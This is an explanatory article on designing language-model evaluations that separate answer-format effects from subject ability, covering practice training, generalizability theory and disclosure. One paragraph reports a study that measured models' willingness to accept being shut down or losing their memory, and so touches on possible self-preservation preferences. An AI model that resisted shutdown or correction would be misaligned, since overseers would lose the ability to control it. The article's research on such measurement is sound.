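Every version of this approach requires access to the model's parameters or to a service that adjusts them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers do not make fine-tuning easy, and say that "the problem is with the model provider". They hope that demand for such evaluations will encourage companies to allow fine-tuning. Test-time reinforcement learning needs no training set, but it still changes the model, so it does not help with closed models either.

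A developer could run the shared training on its own model and publish the result, but outsiders would have to trust that it had added no other training. Evaluators who can only send prompts have to use solved examples instead, which raised agreement between benchmarks much less than fine-tuning did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The models in that study had at most 14 billion parameters. It is unknown whether equal training would change the order of the strongest commercial models, and only their developers can find out.

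## How to design an evaluation that separates format from ability

An evaluator has to decide what a score is for before deciding whether the model should practise. The evaluator can choose among three questions, and each requires a different amount of preparation.

| Question | Preparation before the test | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model do as released? | None | A company that will use it unchanged |
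| How well does it do once it is used to the format? | Practice in the format, on other subjects | A researcher comparing what models know |
| What is the most it could do? | Practice, better prompts, longer reasoning and tools | A government worried about misuse |

Britain's AI Security Institute cites research in which techniques for drawing out a model's abilities improved results as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would. A test meant to rule out a dangerous ability can therefore be badly wrong if evaluators test the model only as released. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, says evaluators should always score every model's answers in the same way but may adapt prompts to each model if they want to know what it can do.

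Evaluators have good reason to count adaptation to new formats as part of ability, and so to test without practice. Users often ask for answers in unfamiliar formats, such as a supplier's order sheet or a hospital's own severity scale, and few train the model first. The International Network advises matching test conditions to real use as far as is practical, which supports testing without practice when the test is meant to predict usefulness.

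Evaluators need to measure how well a model adapts to unfamiliar formats separately from its subject knowledge. Otherwise, a low chemistry score could mean either that the model knows little chemistry or that it adapts slowly. A single unfamiliar format is a poor test of adaptation, because one developer may have trained on that format and another may not. An evaluator could instead invent several formats after the models are released, then report how far each model's score drops at first and how many examples it needs to recover.

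### The same questions in two formats, before and after practice

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 chemistry questions with four options each. In the familiar format, the model answers with a letter. In the unfamiliar one, it divides 100 percent among the options, and the answer counts as right if the correct option gets the largest share. Random guessing would score about 25 percent either way, so it can't create a gap between the formats.

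The model answers every question in both formats. The evaluator then trains it to write shares on questions about films and sport, and asks the chemistry questions again in both formats. These results are invented:

| Format | Before practice | After practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (familiar) | 80% | 81% | +1 |
| Shares (unfamiliar) | 62% | 77% | +15 |
| Gap | 18 | 4 | −14 |

The format-specific gain is 15 − 1 = 14 points. Subtracting the change in the letter score removes any general improvement in chemistry answers from the training. If the model has no trouble with letters, the formula from the first section gives *f*, the chance of using the shares format correctly, as 0.67 before practice and 0.93 after.

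A percentage point is harder to gain near 80 percent than near 60, so the calculation is worth repeating in log odds. On that scale the gap shrinks from 0.90 to 0.24, a fall of 73 percent instead of the 78 percent measured in percentage points, and the conclusion holds. If errors are independent, the 14-point gain has a standard error of about 2.7 points with 1,000 questions, but 8.5 points with 100, which is too large to be of much use.

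Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the format, such as making its replies longer. A second copy of the model should therefore practise on the same film and sport questions but answer with letters instead of shares. If that copy then scores 70 percent on chemistry questions answered in shares, and the copy that practised shares scores 77 percent, only 7 of the 15 points gained came from practising shares.

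Studies of people need a similar control because taking a test twice raises scores even without training. Researchers who test a training course often have a comparison group take the test twice without the course, as *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* describes. A language model with fixed parameters retains nothing from the earlier test if it gets each question in a new session, so the evaluator can safely reuse the questions.

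The remaining 4 points could be due to too little practice, or to the shares format making the task itself harder, as JSON seems to do for some models on hard mathematics.

### What to practise on, and for how long

The practice must not teach chemistry, because subtracting the letter gain removes only the effect of new knowledge that helps in both formats. In the study by Elhelo and colleagues, facts carried over unevenly between formats. A model that practised shares on chemistry questions might therefore learn facts that it could use only when writing shares, and the evaluator would mistake the resulting gain for skill with the format.

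Rewording practice questions doesn't make their content unrelated to the test. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of computer-generated test questions, people gain 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when they retake an identical test, enough to move an average person to about the 65th percentile. They gain 0.22 to 0.23 on a different version, but if that version differs only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test. A mathematics problem with new names and numbers is therefore still practice for the original. Questions that the model already answers correctly with letters are good for practice, because they leave it little to learn except the format.

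To find out how much practice is enough, the evaluator trains separate copies of the model on different numbers of examples and plots the scores. In the invented case, the shares score might be 62 percent with no examples, 68 with 10, 73 with 30, 76 with 100, and 77 with 300 or 1,000. The curve levels off at about 300 examples. The evaluator also plots the letter score, because a drop would mean that training had begun to damage the model.

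Research on people gives no general rule for where such a curve levels off. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 122 studies with 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third test. But in *Plateau of practice effects and noise with repeat SDMT testing*, scores on a symbol-digit matching test rose by about half a point per attempt until the 18th. The leveling-off point also depends on what is measured. Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018), in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, found that people were still getting faster at the fourth test.

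Models may also need different amounts of practice before their scores level off. If the aim is to compare their knowledge, each model should get practice examples until its own score stops rising, because a fixed number would be too few for models that learn the format more slowly.

The evaluator should decide when to stop practice using questions that don't count toward the final score. Otherwise, a lucky result at 300 examples could determine both the amount of practice and the reported gain. The International Network recommends keeping two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test, but calls the percentages a rule of thumb. But leaving only 250 of the 1,000 questions here for the final test would double the standard error of the 14-point gain to 5.4 points.

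### Testing a third format

The evaluator can test how widely the new skill carries over by using a format the model has not practised, such as ranking the four options from most to least likely. If practice with shares also raises the ranking score while the letter score stays the same, the model has probably learned something broader, such as comparing all the options before answering. If the ranking score doesn't change, the skill is specific to shares. If the ranking score falls, the model may now be writing shares regardless of the instructions.

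Evaluators who test many models can also use a check that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Measurements of the same ability by different methods should agree more closely than measurements of different abilities by the same method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this idea to 56 benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. In the chemistry example, chemistry scores from answers in shares should correlate more strongly with chemistry scores from answers in letters than with history scores from answers in shares. If the opposite is true, the test mostly measures skill with shares. Practice should then bring scores on the two chemistry tests into closer agreement.

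### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory estimates how much a format distorts comparisons between models. It treats each condition of measurement, such as the question or the format, as a facet, and splits the variance in scores among the facets and their interactions. For model m, item i and format f, a single score is

score = average + m + i + f + mi + mf + if + mif

The term f is the effect of a format on all models, and mf, the model-by-format interaction, is how much more or less the format affects a particular model. The last term also contains random error.

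If the shares format lowers every model's score by 18 points, the ranking stays the same. An interaction between item and format doesn't change the ranking either, as long as every model answers the same questions. Tavakol and Brennan (2013) state the general rule for students in *Medical education assessment*: a ranking depends on the interactions between students and facets, while absolute scores also depend on the facets themselves.

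The interactions that involve the model are model-by-item (mi), model-by-format (mf) and model-by-item-by-format (mif). The two that involve items shrink as the test gets longer, because the evaluator averages over more questions. The mf term doesn't shrink, because every added question uses the same format. In a long test, the format can therefore reorder the models only through mf.

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the differences between models' average scores that would persist with other formats and questions:

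coefficient = V(m) / [V(m) + V(mf)/F + V(mi)/I + V(mif)/(F·I)]

Here V is the variance of a term, F is the number of formats and I is the number of items, each asked in every format. Suppose V(m) is 0.010, V(mf) is 0.006, V(mi) is 0.020 and V(mif) is 0.100. With one format and 500 items, the coefficient is 0.62. Using 5,000 items raises it only to 0.624. Asking 125 items in four formats still takes 500 answers but raises the coefficient to 0.84.

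Calculations like this are called decision studies because they help researchers choose a design before paying for it. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives an invented example of a writing test in which the essay topic changes the writers' ranking much more than the rater does. In that case, adding topics helps more than adding raters.

The evaluator must still decide which formats to include in the calculation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all the similar questions it might have contained. The same distinction applies between accuracy on a fixed set of formats and accuracy on all the similar formats that might have been tested. A company that will only use JSON, for example, has no reason to average over histograms.

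### Variance shares in recent studies

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between questions within subject categories accounted for 72.2 percent of the variance in the estimated average MMLU score. The interaction between question and model accounted for 10.5 percent, differences between models for 6.7 percent, and everything involving the prompt for 2.7 percent. However, Messing kept the answer format the same in every version of the prompt, because a new format may change what the test measures, and recommends studying format as a separate factor. The prompt and its interactions with the model also explained little of the variance in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) reports stable rankings after averaging over many prompts.

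Effects are larger in studies that vary the format itself. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026), 11 open models rated eight symptoms from 189 interviews, using digits, letters or letters in reverse order. Differences between models explained 30.0 percent of the variance in total scores, the model-by-format interaction 15.8 percent, and stable differences between patients only 10.5 percent. When A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of patients flagged as depressed changed by a median of 21 percentage points. These figures describe how severely the models rated patients, and models that rate more severely aren't necessarily less able.

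Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five prompt formats, including forced choices and exchange rates, to measure how willing models were to accept each of 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 87.6 percent came from the combination of model, format and outcome, and only 12.4 percent would remain if the format changed. Even averaged over all five formats, the reliability coefficient was 0.348, and Hung estimates that raising it to 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Preferences may be an extreme case, since a model may have no settled preference to measure, whereas a chemistry question has a right answer.

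*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applies the theory to probes of a model's internal activations. For these probes, the interaction between the model and the text around each question was 13.4 times as large as that between the model and the question. The coefficient was 0.018 with a single surrounding text. Adding unlimited questions would raise it to only 0.021, while adding surrounding texts would raise it to 0.541.

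The percentages in these studies are not comparable because Hung counts only variance that separates models, while Messing counts all the variance in an average score. Estimates from a few models can also be very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251 for six models on four safety benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, but this gap includes any difference between the scorers, since a program read the multiple-choice letters and a second language model graded the open answers.

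Averages can also hide format effects that differ between models or cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases, each in a multiple-choice and a free-response version. The models passed 8 of 42 attempts with multiple choice and 12 with free response, a difference of only four. But 16 verdicts changed with the format, 10 in favour of free response and 6 in favour of multiple choice. Some verdicts might also change between two runs in the same format, so this design needs repeated runs for comparison. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the ranking of three small models depended on whether they answered closed questions, rating scales or open questions.

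Lin, Hung and Messing measured models without giving them practice in the formats. An evaluator could estimate the variances before and after practice to see whether the interaction shrinks. In the invented example, if practice cut V(mf) from 0.006 to 0.001, the coefficient for a single format with 500 questions would rise from 0.62 to 0.89. If V(mf) hardly changed, the formats would probably differ in something other than familiarity.

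### When practice becomes coaching

Practice may also teach the model tricks for picking answers, which Messick, writing about human coaching, distinguished from familiarity with a test. A model that practises dividing percentages among answer options could learn that the longest option is usually right and give it 70 percent every time. The 14-point gain would look the same whether it came from this trick or from familiarity with the format.

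Retest studies show that a gain alone can't show which kind of learning took place. People improve on a new version of a test even if nobody has taught them anything. They may know the instructions better, feel less nervous or have found shortcuts, but *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* describes the causes as not yet fully understood.

The evaluator can make shortcuts harder to learn by varying the position and length of the correct option in the practice questions. The final test can include questions where likely shortcuts fail, such as ones whose longest option is wrong. A model that has learned to use the format should also improve on these questions.

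A stronger check compares the scores with an outside measure of the same ability, such as experts' marks for written chemistry answers. If practice removes a format problem, the models' scores in shares should agree more closely with the experts' marks afterwards, but if it teaches tricks, the scores may rise without agreeing any better. Measuring consistency can't replace this check. Lin's raters gave very consistent answers across the eight symptoms, but their consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well they identified patients with depression.

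Developers can also give their own models practice on the answer format before the evaluation. Giving every model the same practice during the evaluation may not fully remove that advantage, which is another reason to publish scores with and without that practice.

### What to disclose

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish, at a minimum, the exact prompt template, the text-generation settings, the rule for ordering items, the number of prompt versions and how they combined the scores. The International Network adds the model version and provider, the scoring settings, the full logs and a record of the settings evaluators tried and rejected. NIST, the US standards agency, also aims to make automated benchmarks easier to reproduce with its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026.

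An evaluation that includes practice should report all four scores from the crossed experiment, because a model that scores 77 percent after practice could have started at 62 or at 76. It should also report the subject, format and number of the practice examples, the practice curve, the result in the third format and the uncertainty of each gap.

The report should also give the share of unusable replies for each model and format. In Hung's study, 71.9 percent of answers were usable when the prompt asked for an exchange rate, compared with 92.3 percent when it graded intensity in words. Three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. Leaving out unusable replies without saying so would hide the format problem the evaluation was meant to measure.

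### When the weights are closed

Evaluators who can't change a model's parameters can run the crossed experiment in the prompt. Before each chemistry question, they show the model film and sport questions answered in shares. In the control condition, they show the same questions answered with letters. Increasing the number of examples from 0 to 2, 8, 32 and 128 gives a practice curve. The examples should contain no worked reasoning, and the model's reasoning settings should stay the same throughout, because longer reasoning could raise the score on its own. Running the conditions side by side also helps, in case the provider changes its service partway through.

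If the gap closes under these conditions, that is good evidence of a format problem, but a gap that remains is harder to interpret. Examples in a prompt may teach the model less than fine-tuning would. Developers could help by letting outside evaluators fine-tune a model through a controlled service, without giving them the weights.

Another option is to correct the scores without changing the model. Lin used 40 interviews with known questionnaire results to reset each rater's threshold so that it flagged about the right share of people. Accuracy on the other interviews rose from 61 to 75 percent, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a patient fell from 40 to 20 percent. Resetting the threshold can correct a rater that is too strict or too lenient, but it can't change how the rater ranks patients. When Lin made reasonably accurate raters flag equal numbers of people, pairs of raters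 still disagreed about 18 percent of patients.
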